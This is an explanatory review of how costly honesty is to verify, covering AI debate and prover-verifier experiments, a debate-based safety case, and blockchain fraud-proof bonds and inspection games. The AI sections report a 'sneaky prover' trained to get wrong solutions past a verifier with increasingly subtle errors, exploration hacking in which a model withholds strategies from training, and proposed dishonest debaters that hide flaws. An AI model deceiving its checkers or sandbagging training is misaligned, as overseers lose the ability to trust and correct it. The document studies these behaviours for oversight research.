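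Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed almost identical to the original model's. Guan and Hou judged that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well.

Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did not solve the problem. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

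Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. They argue that the problem goes beyond scale, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the mismatch from those of scale. All the models were small, and many of the debates may have failed simply because the models could not follow a long passage. It is also unsurprising that the prover did not change, because it was updated only once every five rounds, for at most 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds, and the penalty held it close to its starting point.

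The theorem also assumes that the estimator gives good probabilities, that arguments are stable and that the judge is reliable. None of these assumptions held in the experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, which describes what happens if the right estimator exists and training finds it. It is better evidence that such an estimator may be hard to find, which the proof does not rule out.

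The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments. The debates were short, no one planted hidden flaws, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then collecting coherent subclaims and training the estimator on them before the two sides compete. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws and unequal checking effort only after these steps. Li and colleagues' protocol could be a useful comparison because its honest opponent does not have to adapt to each new prover.

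### The price of being checkable

An honest party also gives something up when it makes its work easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues measured one form of this loss in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A prover-verifier game trains a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. A larger model plays both a helpful prover, which tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover, which tries to get wrong solutions accepted.

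The game made correct solutions easier for both the verifier and people to follow. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Later rounds of training recovered part of the loss, but over the same rounds the sneaky prover's errors became more subtle and people caught fewer of them.

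Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid nearly all of the accuracy loss by using two models. The solver trains only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, while keeping the answer. On 1,024 school-level problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached 22.3%.

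That comparison probably overstates the advantage, since the ordinary game lost 35 points here and only 20 in the 2024 study. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the loss may have occurred because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Translation also doesn't correct the solver's errors, so about 43% of the translated solutions were still wrong.

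The honest side now needs more compute to produce every solution twice and train a second model. This may be worthwhile, because a translator uses a predictable amount of compute per answer, whereas a 20-point loss of accuracy may make a model useless for difficult work. The experiment also gave the dishonest translator the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. In practice, a dishonest party may have to work that out itself.

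### What a safety case needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The debate-based safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might work for twelve hours in an offline data centre and produce a paper that would take people one or two weeks. The developers want to show that it rarely gives wrong answers, and that a few wrong answers could not cause a catastrophe.

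Their argument requires three things from training. The first is a pair of debaters that can play the game well with realistic compute. The sketch allows the estimator a polynomial factor more compute than the prover, but elsewhere it gives "only slightly more compute" as an example of what efficiency could mean. A bound like the one in the revised theorem, which came to 35 billion operations for a 1,000-bit question, might meet the first standard but would clearly fail the second.

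Second, training has to stabilise, and the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and the two did not seem to be cycling through counter-strategies. But the resulting behaviour was only partly honest, because by then the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even though it was instructed to confirm correct ones.

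The third requirement is that training converges to the right solution. The main danger that Buhl and colleagues identify is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. An honest critic can't win with an objection that it never tries. One proposed check is to keep training the estimator while holding the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

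Even with good training, honesty may be difficult to express because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, knowledge a model has gained from many examples may need a very large tree of arguments to justify it step by step. This difficulty continues after deployment, when the developers still assess the agent's answers and actions through debate. They also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it wins every time. Adding more debates gives greater protection against false papers but also rejects more true ones. An honest paper with a 95% chance of winning each of ten independent debates has only about a 60% chance of winning them all.

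Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. The questions they say experiments still need to answer include whether obfuscated arguments emerge in training and whether stability is a problem in practice.

### How to measure the cost ratio

Data like Arcadia Alignment's could give a first estimate of the cost ratio. Researchers would exclude the correct solutions, so that the critic is always the honest party, and let the proposer pick the most convincing of ten wrong ones. They would then increase the number of critiques until the judge rejected the solution 90% of the time. If that took 30 critiques, the cost ratio would be 3, assuming that a critique costs as much as a solution.

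A fuller experiment would train the dishonest debater to hide flaws, because ordinary attempts at a problem may never produce an obfuscated argument. It could use programs that pass data through 10, 20, 30 or 40 functions and whose output is known. The dishonest debater would defend a false claim about the output, and the honest one would try to refute it. In separate debates, the honest debater would defend a true claim, since a rule that helps expose lies may also defeat correct arguments.

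The researchers would count everything each side generates, including private reasoning and discarded drafts. For each dishonest budget, they would raise the honest budget until the honest side won 90% of debates. Suppose the dishonest debater uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the honest one needs 4,000 for a problem with ten functions. The ratio of the honest budget to the dishonest one is then 4. If the ratio rises to 8 for twenty functions and 16 for forty, it grows in proportion to the number of functions. If it multiplies by ten with every ten additional functions, it reaches 4,000 at forty, and larger budgets will soon stop helping.

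The honest side will lose some debates for reasons other than failing to find the flaw. To identify these, the researchers could repeat the debates it lost and tell it where the flaw is. If it then wins, it had lacked the compute to find the flaw. If it still loses, the judge is the obstacle, and more compute for searching will not help.

The same problems could also test the theory of stability. Some programs would give the wrong output after a single error, and others only after many. Random sampling should find the flaws much faster in the second group. Running ordinary recursive debate and prover-estimator debate on both groups could show whether trained models follow the same pattern.

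Estimating a 90% win rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 debates. Testing six budgets for each side and four program sizes would mean 144 combinations, which would require roughly 20,000 debates for false claims and another 20,000 for true ones. That is a large experiment, but Arcadia Alignment already made about 52,500 model calls for each question, at a cost of around $500.

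## Bonds and challenges: who runs out of money first

Blockchain developers have already had to work out the cost ratio in money, because their dispute systems protect real funds. Arbitrum is an optimistic rollup, which means Ethereum accepts the results it posts after about a week unless someone disputes them. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held by the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at more than $30 billion.

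The judge in these disputes is a program on Ethereum, where computation is so expensive that the program can check only a tiny part of the work. The dishonest party posts a false result, such as one that gives it other users' deposits, and the honest party has to contest it before the week ends.

### Halving the dispute

Two parties run the same computation from the same starting point and post different results, each with a bond. As in the recursive form of doubly-efficient debate, they then keep halving the disputed stretch until a single step remains. The judge checks that step, and whoever was wrong about it loses their bond. A dispute over a trillion steps takes about 40 halvings, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion.

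Obfuscated arguments are again not a danger, because both parties can run the whole computation, and an honest party wins every contest it can afford to finish. But each move costs a transaction fee, some moves require a bond, and the honest party gets its money back only after it has won. A dishonest party that cannot win the argument can still try to outspend its opponent. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) therefore guarantees that one honest agent can stop a fraud, provided it has "enough tokens to participate".

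### One attacker with many identities

One person can open a thousand accounts and post a different false result from each. In early designs, every honest party also had to post its own bond. It could not rely on anyone else to defend the correct result, because a dishonest account could post that result and then lose on purpose by defending it badly.

If everyone fights at once, every honest party faces every attacker. Under the formula in *BoLD*, 20 honest parties and 1,000 false claims produce 20,000 contests. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) estimates the fees for one contest in a newer design at up to 0.05 ether. Even at 0.05 ether each, 20,000 contests would cost the honest side 1,000 ether.

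If each party fights only one contest at a time, the attacker can stall instead. It backs a false result with one account and the correct result with all its others, which then lose to the first account one by one, as slowly as the rules allow. The delay is roughly two challenge periods for each of the attacker's accounts, so with one-week periods, ten accounts can hold up withdrawals for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum's original system was open to this attack, so only approved parties could take part.

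### How strangers can share the work

Newer designs make each party commit to every intermediate state and the final result. The party computes a short fingerprint of each state, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. Changing any state changes the final fingerprint. To halve the dispute, a party must post a fingerprint for each half, and the two must combine into the one already on record.

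This leaves only one valid way to defend a correct commitment, so nobody can post one and then lose on purpose. Any honest stranger can make the next move, even if the person who posted the commitment disappears or is dishonest. The honest side needs only one bond for its result, and the 20,000 contests in the example fall to 1,000. Arbitrum also provides a contract that lets strangers pool money for a bond without trusting each other.

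The drawback is the compute needed to fingerprint every state. For a computation of 2⁵⁵ steps, *BoLD* describes a version that first fingerprints only every 2²⁵th state, which takes about a billion fingerprints. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to the steps between two consecutive fingerprinted states, they fingerprint every state in between, which takes another 34 million. The version designed for Arbitrum has three such levels.

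Each level needs new bonds, which gives the attacker another way to drain the honest side's funds. A thousand false claims at one level can force the honest side to post a thousand bonds at the next level down, even though the attacker need not post any there. Arbitrum therefore reduces the bond at each level, from 3,600 ether for a result to 555 and then 79 ether for the two levels of challenge. A thousand false results cost the attacker 3.6 million ether and can force the honest side to post 555,000. The attacker pays 6.49 ether for each ether the honest side posts, close to Arbitrum's official resource ratio of 6.46, which also includes fees.

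Arbitrum proposed these bonds in October 2024 and switched the system on in February 2025. Its published figures are not entirely consistent. The *BoLD FAQ* lists 1,110 ether in challenge bonds to resolve a dispute fully, but 555 and 79 ether add up to 634.

### How much capital each design needs

Nehab and colleagues, who developed Dave at the research arm of Cartesi, another rollup project, wrote that an honest side needs capital equal to 51% of what the attacker is willing to burn in Optimism's system, and 13.4% in BoLD. They also said that an attacker 6.5 times better funded than the honest side would defeat BoLD. The two BoLD figures do not match, because 1/6.5 is 15.4%.

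The 13.4% figure is probably the honest side's share of what both sides spend together. If the attacker spends 6.46 ether for each honest ether, that share is 1/7.46, or 13.4%. The correct ratio of honest spending to attacker spending is about 15.5%. This is consistent with Nehab and colleagues' worked example, in which the honest side spends 461,539 ether against an attack of 3 million.

The 51% probably has the same origin. A 51% share of the total means the honest side needs about 1.04 ether for each of the attacker's. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a 2025 post by Dave's developers, puts the requirement at one for one. Optimism's system requires a bond with every move, including each halving, so the honest side has to match the attacker throughout.

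*BoLD* describes a resource ratio of 10 as quite realistic, which would mean the honest side needs only 10% of the attacker's resources. But raising the ratio also raises the bonds for everyone. Arbitrum estimates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of a million ether just to open a challenge.

Dave reduces the honest side's costs by matching false claims against each other. In each round, it sorts the surviving claims into groups of up to four and matches each claim against the others in its group, so the honest side never has more than three opponents at a time. Two different false claims contradict each other as well as the truth, so one can eliminate the other.

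A claim is eliminated once it has failed to win its group 21 times. This allowance protects an honest claim whose moves an attacker blocks. Causing each such loss takes at least eight hours of blocking, and the design assumes that nobody can block moves for more than a week in total. The developers calculate that an attacker can cause at most 20 such losses, one fewer than elimination requires.

If the attacker posts a million false claims with a bond of 3 ether each, the dispute lasts about 47 rounds of 18 hours, or five weeks. The honest side pays for three contests a round, roughly 7 ether altogether, and needs one bond of 3 ether. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of false claims, so multiplying the claims by 16 adds only a few rounds.

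The table compares the designs for an attack of 3 million ether, assuming that nobody blocks honest moves. The figure for Optimism's system is scaled up from the one-for-one estimate.

| Design | Honest side needs (ether) | Cost ratio | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimism's system | 3,000,000 | 1 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | about 465,000 | 0.155 | 1 week |
| BoLD, one level | 4,000 | 0.0013 | 1 week |
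| Dave | 10 | 0.000003 | 5 weeks |

Even with a cost ratio far below 1, the honest side may be unable to raise enough money while the dispute is running. It would need 465,000 ether, which is $930 million at $2,000 per ether. These figures are calculations by competing developers, and no attack on this scale has tested them. One commenter on an Arbitrum research post said of the halving game that "it's really not happening".

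### Buying delay

In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup, who co-wrote *BoLD*, argues that the fair comparison is between Dave and BoLD with one level. Dave avoids extra levels by using a cryptographic proof for the last step, and BoLD could do the same.

Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond and P the fees for defeating one false claim. The attacker can post T/B false claims, so the honest side needs at most (T/B)P + B. A higher bond means fewer false claims but a larger deposit for the honest side. The sum is lowest when B = √(TP), where it equals 2√(TP). If T is 3 million ether and P is 1.3 ether, the best bond is about 2,000 ether and the honest side needs about 4,000.

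An attacker with four times the money then only doubles the honest side's costs, but only if the designers set the bond with the larger attack in mind. If the bond rises with each claim, the designers don't have to guess the size of the attack, and the bond stays tiny when nobody is attacking. When the first claim needs a bond of P, the second 2P and so on, the honest side needs about 2√(2TP), or 5,600 ether in this example.

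Shoup mainly objects that Dave makes delay too cheap. Even in a faster variant with ten-hour rounds, a single false claim costs an attacker 3 ether and prolongs the dispute by 1.75 days. If everyone were trying to withdraw the million ether then held on Arbitrum, and could have earned 5% a year on it elsewhere, the delay would cost them about 200 ether. Delaying an ordinary week's withdrawals would cost only about 1.4 ether, but single withdrawals of 100,000 ether do occur, and delaying one would cost its owner about 24 ether.

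Arbitrum set its bond at 3,600 ether to deter attackers from delaying withdrawals. It estimated that holding up every withdrawal for an extra week would cost users $3.27 million, and recommended a bond worth more than $3.7 million. With a small bond, almost anyone could afford to defend a true claim, but also to slow the system down.

### Who gets the confiscated bonds

Refunds reduce the final cost of honesty, but they arrive too late to help a party that has already run out of money. They can also be hard to assign. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that the program on Ethereum can identify the correct top-level result but not which lower-level bonds supported it, so the refunds need an additional procedure. The foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a fee that compensates honest parties for the income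 they lose while the main bond is locked up.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) eases the shortage of cash during the dispute by having the honest party fight a few opponents at first, then use the rewards to pay for the next round's bonds and fees. An honest party that starts with one opponent and doubles the number each round can defeat 1,023 in ten rounds without adding more bond money of its own.

Confiscating a bond deters fraud only if the attacker can't get the money back. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study an attacker who posts a false result and then exposes it from a second account. Suppose the attacker forfeits a bond of 100 ether, of which 80 goes to a single successful challenger and 20 is burned. If the attacker's second account wins the reward, the failed fraud costs the attacker 20 ether instead of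 100, and an honest party that checked the computation earns nothing.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the attacker sells the right to go first, honest challengers lose money however large the bond is. The attacker can outbid everyone because it pays the winning bid to itself. If an outsider runs the auction, competition drives up the bids until almost none of the reward is left to cover the cost of checking.

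Sharing the reward among everyone who submits a valid challenge works better. If four of ten challengers belong to the attacker, it recovers 32 ether and loses 68. Each honest challenger earns 8 ether, and at least breaks even if finding and proving the fraud costs no more than that. But with 100 challengers, each share would shrink to 0.8 ether, so the bond has to grow with the number of challengers. Lee and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the challengers, which is a strong assumption when anyone can open another account.

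Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for long contests. Shoup suggests that an honest side facing about ten false claims should stop halving and publish one proof that its entire result is correct. Shoup estimates that the honest side would then never need more than 1.8 ether, however many false claims the attacker posted. Arbitrum could instead prove every result in advance, but this might cost $14 million a year.

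In *Best of Both Worlds?*, Teixeira is more sceptical about existing systems that use a separate proof to refute each false claim. BOB, a rollup that uses one of these systems, divides each result into 3,600 slices. An attacker could post 3,600 false claims, each with an error in a different slice, and the honest party would have to prove every slice. If the honest party had only a hundredth of the necessary computing power, the network would run at a hundredth of its normal speed throughout the attack. The attacker could also refute its own claims and collect the bonds meant to pay for honest proofs.

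### Paying to keep honest moves out

An attacker can also pay the people who decide which transactions enter each Ethereum block to leave out the honest party's moves. Berger and colleagues model this as a series of auctions, one for each block. The honest party offers a fee to include its next move, and the attacker sees the offer and can bid more to keep the move out. The winner pays their bid.

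Let T be the number of blocks in the challenge period and N the number of moves the honest party has to make. With a budget of D, the honest party can offer D/N in every block. To stop it, the attacker has to outbid it in T − N + 1 blocks, which costs D(T − N + 1)/N. Berger and colleagues prove that the attacker can force a win if it has at least that much money, and that otherwise the honest party can.

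Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 50,400 in seven days, and a BoLD dispute needs at most about 60 honest moves. The attacker therefore needs about 839 times the honest party's budget. A post also titled *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* applies this ratio to an attacker with $10 billion, roughly the value it could steal from Arbitrum, and finds that the honest side needs about $12 million.

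That falls to $5.6 million if some block producers follow Ethereum's default rule, which fills blocks with the transactions that pay the highest fee per unit of computation. To keep an honest move out of such a block, the attacker has to fill nearly the whole block with better-paying transactions, at about 60 times the honest fee. Berger and colleagues estimate that about 2% of block producers follow this rule.

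The long challenge period gives the honest side most of its advantage, because the honest side needs only 60 successful blocks while the attacker has to win almost every block in the period. Shortening the period from seven days to one would speed up settlement, but the attacker would then need only 119 times the honest budget, and the honest side would have to set aside $84 million against the same attack.

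### Checking machine-learning computations

Verde, a system that Arun and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn published in 2025, applies the halving method to machine learning. A client who cannot train a model alone pays two or more providers to run the same training job. If the results differ, the providers find the first training step at which they disagree, then the first operation they disagree on within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The judge repeats only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

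In a job with 100,000 training steps of 10,000 operations each, about 17 halvings would find the disputed step, and 14 more would find the disputed operation within it. The judge then repeats only that operation, out of a billion in the job. The honest provider still has to run the entire job, so the client pays for the training at least twice.

For this to work, two honest providers must get exactly the same result, which isn't automatic in machine learning. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders. Verde therefore fixes the order, so any difference between results points to an error or cheating.

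This kind of refereed check can show that a provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but not that the program was a good choice or that the model's answers are true.

### When the last step is a judgement

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) applies staking to questions that a final calculation can't settle. In its main example, traders bet on which AI model is better at a task and can also submit test questions with answers. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, each model's score is the share it answered correctly. A random draw then picks the winner, with higher-scoring models more likely to win. An AI judge checks the submissions by default, and traders who disagree with a ruling can stake money to dispute it.

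The draw limits what a trader can gain by withholding inconvenient questions. Suppose two models score 60% and 40% on 1,000 questions, and the draw gives the better one an 88% chance of winning. Changing that model's result on one question moves its chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. The defence against invented or faulty questions depends instead on the AI judge and the staked disputes. Hossain and colleagues argue that checking a solution is easier than producing one. But they leave out the cost of gathering evidence by assuming that traders already have it, so their results do not show whether honest traders can afford to take part.

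An honest challenger can also lose its bond when the final ruling depends on a judge who makes mistakes. In a rollup, the challenger can run the disputed step beforehand and be sure of getting the bond back. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the bond is 100, the reward for winning has to exceed about 11 to cover the risk of losing the bond, before the cost of any checking. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the reward has to exceed about 43.

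The same judging errors make a many-identity attack more dangerous. False claims about a calculation fail every time an honest party can afford to contest them, however many the attacker posts. With a judge who errs 10% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. If each success is worth 2,000, the attacker expects a profit unless they risk more than 222 on each attempt, so bonds have to grow with the value at stake.

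Strangers also find it harder to share the work of defending an argument than that of defending a computation. Honest parties who run the same program will make identical commitments, so either can continue the other's defence. Honest reviewers, however, may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. The halving method could find their first disagreement, but the judge could not settle it by repeating a step.

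When people make the final ruling, an attacker can also try to buy it. *Accord* (2026) describes disputes in which jurors stake money and earn a fee if they vote with the final ruling. In its example, a client and a freelance developer disagree over whether the developer delivered work worth 2,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. An attacker could control the ruling by acquiring most of the jurors' stake or by bribing them, so the jury can safely decide only disputes worth less than the cheaper of the two. If a majority of the stake cost $50,000 but bribes cost $8,000, the jury could safely decide the developer's case but not one worth $20,000. The honest side could lose the larger case even with better evidence and enough money for every bond.

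## Random checks, penalties and paying for checks that find nothing

Bonds and challenges stop a false claim only if someone checks it in time. A check costs money even if it finds nothing, and most claims are true. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which one party decides whether to cheat and another decides whether to check.

### The inspection game

A claimant gains g from a false claim that nobody checks, and loses F if a checker catches it. A check costs c and earns the checker a reward R if the claim is false.

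If the checker always checks, the claimant stops cheating and the checks waste money. If the checker then stops, cheating pays again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

Suppose a false claim earns its maker g if it goes unchecked and brings a penalty F if it is checked. If the checker examines a share q of claims, a false claim earns (1 − q)g − qF on average. This equals zero, the payoff from honesty, when q = g/(g + F). Suppose also that each check costs the checker c and earns a reward R if the claim is false. If a share s of claims is false, a check earns sR − c on average, which is zero when s = c/R.

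With g = 100, F = 900, c = 1 and R = 10, the checker examines 10% of claims, and 10% of claims are false. Nine in ten false claims go unchecked, and these make up 9% of all claims.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty reduces checking rather than cheating. If F rises to 9,900, the checker examines only 1% of claims, and 10% of all claims are still false. The share of claims that are both false and unchecked rises to 9.9%. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about criminals and police, and argued that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs to the police. In the example, raising the checker's reward from 10 to 100 cuts cheating from 10% to 1%.

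People do not follow the theory exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play 30 rounds as potential thieves or inspectors. A theft gained the thief 5 points. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if the inspection exposed a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the heavier fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Both fell, and the fine had a stronger effect on theft.

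*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) found in an experiment with 200 people that higher rewards for inspectors also reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but increased inspection, which the theory does not predict. So penalties may deter more than the theory predicts. But the inspectors in the 2009 experiment learned after every round whether their player had stolen, while someone who skips a check on an AI system's work may never find out what they missed.

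### When only discoveries pay

c/R is also the rate of false claims below which checking loses money. If one claim in a million is false and a check costs $1, the reward has to be at least $1 million for the checker to break even. Checkers earn R only when they find a false claim, so the verifier's dilemma gets worse as claimants become more honest. *opML* (2024), which describes a dispute system for the outputs of AI models, adds the loss L that a checker suffers if a false result gets through. This lowers the threshold to c/(R + L), but a rational checker still won't check a claimant who cheats less often than that.

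Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no system of payments can make it stable for both sides to always be honest if checkers report only "success" or "fail", true claims always pass and checking has a cost. When every claim is true, a checker can report "success" without looking, give the same answer as one who checked, and avoid the cost. Once checkers stop looking, the side making the claims gains by cheating.

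Taking the reward out of the cheat's deposit ties R to F, so a larger deposit does reduce cheating, but it may still not make the system safer. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) gives an example in which a cheat could steal $1 billion and a check costs $1. Whoever exposes a false claim receives the cheat's $1 million deposit, and the checker loses a $100,000 stake if a false claim gets through. In equilibrium, one claim in 1.1 million is false and the checker skips 0.1% of claims.

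Under these formulas, raising the deposit to $100 million makes false claims 91 times rarer, but the checker also skips 91 times as many claims, so the chance that a false claim gets through stays at about one in 1.1 billion. That chance is slightly higher with a deposit of $10 million than with either of the other two deposits.

Adding checkers makes false claims more common because the checkers have to share any reward. With twelve, each examines only 44% of claims, and false claims become almost six times as common, even though the chance that at least one checker examines a given claim is still 99.9%. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend using as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case others go offline.

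*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) also finds that honesty and constant checking are not stable, in a model where checkers can challenge a claim without examining it. In the worked example, a successful lie gains 24 times the claimant's stake. A check costs 1/24 of a stake and earns half a stake if it finds a lie. Landis reports an equilibrium in which 30% of claims are false and the checker sometimes challenges a claim without examining it.

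Those figures cannot be right. If 30% of claims were false, the checker would gain about 0.11 of a stake per claim by checking and lose about 0.55 by challenging without checking, so it would always check. Under the formulas for the basic game, 96% of claims are checked and one in twelve is false. Landis's conclusion still holds, but the failure is milder than those figures imply.

Some people check without a reward. Landis points out that frequent users of a rollup may run a checking node to protect their own transactions or to get its data. But volunteers are not always enough. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, attribute a split that temporarily derailed the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to the verifier's dilemma.

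### Planting errors for checkers to find

If claimants don't make enough false claims for checking to be worthwhile, the system can plant some. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a market for computation on Ethereum, around this idea. The party who solves a task prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and posts a fingerprint of each. A random draw then decides which answer they must submit, and about once in a thousand tasks it is the wrong one.

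Checkers cannot tell which tasks contain a planted error without doing the work. A checker who exposes a planted error wins a jackpot, and the solver then reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets it. The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000.

Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a $100 computation would cost another $500 to $5,000 to oversee. They allow a wide margin because the jackpot has to attract at least one checker to every task, and often attracts more than one.

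Truebit also has to stop people from winning jackpots without checking. When k checkers expose the same planted error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1), so someone who claims it under ten names gets about 2% of it in total. Deposits have to exceed the expected jackpot. Otherwise, a solver could deposit 10 ether, submit a wrong answer, expose it from another account and collect a jackpot of 1,000 ether.

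In theory, planted errors can be much rarer than they are in Truebit. In the example from Mamageishvili and Felten, planting slightly more than one false claim in 1.1 million would make constant checking worthwhile. But Arbitrum posts one claim an hour, so a checker would wait about 125 years on average for a planted error, compared with about six weeks at Truebit's rate. Few people would keep checking for 125 years, even if the expected reward covered their costs.

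Landis objects that checkers may work out which participants plant the errors and examine only their claims, and that someone has to pay for the deposits those participants forfeit. Landis suggests hiding rewards in correct work instead, where only a proper search would find them. A checker then profits from searching even if every claim is true, provided the average reward at least covers the cost of the search.

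These schemes also need someone to decide whether a checker's report is right, which can itself take a lot of work for machine learning. Zhao and colleagues combine planted items with peer prediction, which pays each checker according to how its report compares with other checkers' reports. Under their rules, a checker profits only by doing the work and reporting the result truthfully. This guarantee assumes that the other checkers are honest, except for a limited number who may collude or make trouble.

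### Payouts that return to the cheat

Ordinary dispute systems also have to guard against attackers who use a second account to expose their own false claims. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that an attacker without a second account can do almost as well by auctioning the right to win the dispute first.

Let D be the attacker's deposit, α the share of it that goes to the winner, n the number of bidders and μ the range of values they place on winning. The attacker's expected loss is (1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1). With D = 100, α = 80%, μ = 3 and five bidders, the attacker loses 21 on average instead of the full 100. The expected loss falls to 1 if the winner receives the whole deposit, even though that looks like the strongest possible incentive to check.

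The winning bidder keeps 0.5 on average, before subtracting the cost of taking part. Lee assumes bidders will join if the winner's gain exceeds that cost. But all five pay the cost and only one wins, so the gain has to be five times the cost for an average bidder to break even. Fewer honest checkers may therefore join such an auction than Lee expects.

A smaller α makes these tricks more expensive but brings back the verifier's dilemma. According to Lee, Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of the confiscated deposit, although its governing body can award more. That guaranteed 1% may not cover an honest checker's costs for months of checks that found nothing.

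Lee proposes holding the reward until every challenge to the claim has ended, so that finishing first brings no advantage. Attackers might then copy honest challenges as soon as they appear in the public transaction queue. Alternatively, checkers could submit sealed decisions and reveal them later, which prevents copying but adds transaction fees.

### Paying for proof of work done

The dilemma disappears if checkers can earn money by proving that they did the work, whatever they found. Mamageishvili and Felten suggest a random test. Each checker combines the result of the computation with a secret key, and the combination determines whether the checker has to post a short message. A checker that skips the work can't tell when a message is required, so it will miss some and lose its stake.

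Suppose a check costs $1, posting a message costs another $1, and the test selects 1% of claims. A checker paid $101 per message then breaks even. If the payment is slightly higher, every checker examines every claim, so false claims are certain to be found. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes a similar change to Truebit, replacing planted errors and jackpots with a proof that each solver ran the computation independently.

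One operator can run the computation once and collect payment under many names. In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) calculate how many independent operators a reward can support. Running an Arbitrum node costs about $1 an hour. In the scheme they study, an operator also has to produce a separate cryptographic proof for each registered name, showing that they know the record of the computation. This costs about $0.91 an hour per name.

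Three operators with one name each would need a total reward of at least $5.73 an hour to break even. If one of them registers a second name, it receives half of that reward, or about $2.87, and its costs rise to $2.82, so the second name is profitable. In general, if the total reward doesn't fall as names are added, there can be at most 1 + 2d/c independent operators, where d is the hourly cost of each name and c is the hourly cost of running a node, which gives a limit of two for Arbitrum.

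Longer proofs raise the limit to 29, but each operator then spends at least $14 an hour on proofs to show that it did $1 worth of work. Anchuri and colleagues also consider a total reward that shrinks when too many names register. In their example, 30 names earn $3 an hour each. With 31 names the payment falls to $1 each, so an operator who registers a second name loses money. But with 32 it falls to zero, so someone willing to lose a few dollars an hour could cancel everyone's pay. Fifteen operators with two names each would also be stable.

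Five of the 30 operators in the example are also ready to dispute false claims. Each of the five must lock up about $9.8 million, which costs $56 an hour in lost interest. The total for all 30 is $398 an hour, or about $3.5 million a year. Shoup estimated that proving every Arbitrum result cryptographically would cost $14 million, although that would remove the need for disputes.

### Committing to a rate of checks

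An inspector who can make a binding promise does better than one who decides anew each time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on work by Maschler in 1966, shows that the inspector should commit to the same rate of checks as in the ordinary equilibrium. The other side then has nothing to gain from cheating and stays honest. In the first example, the inspector still checks 10% of claims, at an average cost of 0.1 per claim, but the share of false claims falls from 10% to zero.

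Commitment also restores the usual effect of penalties. The inspector needs to check at least a fraction g/(g + F) of claims, so raising the penalty F from 900 to 9,900 lets it check 1% instead of 10% while cheating stays at zero.

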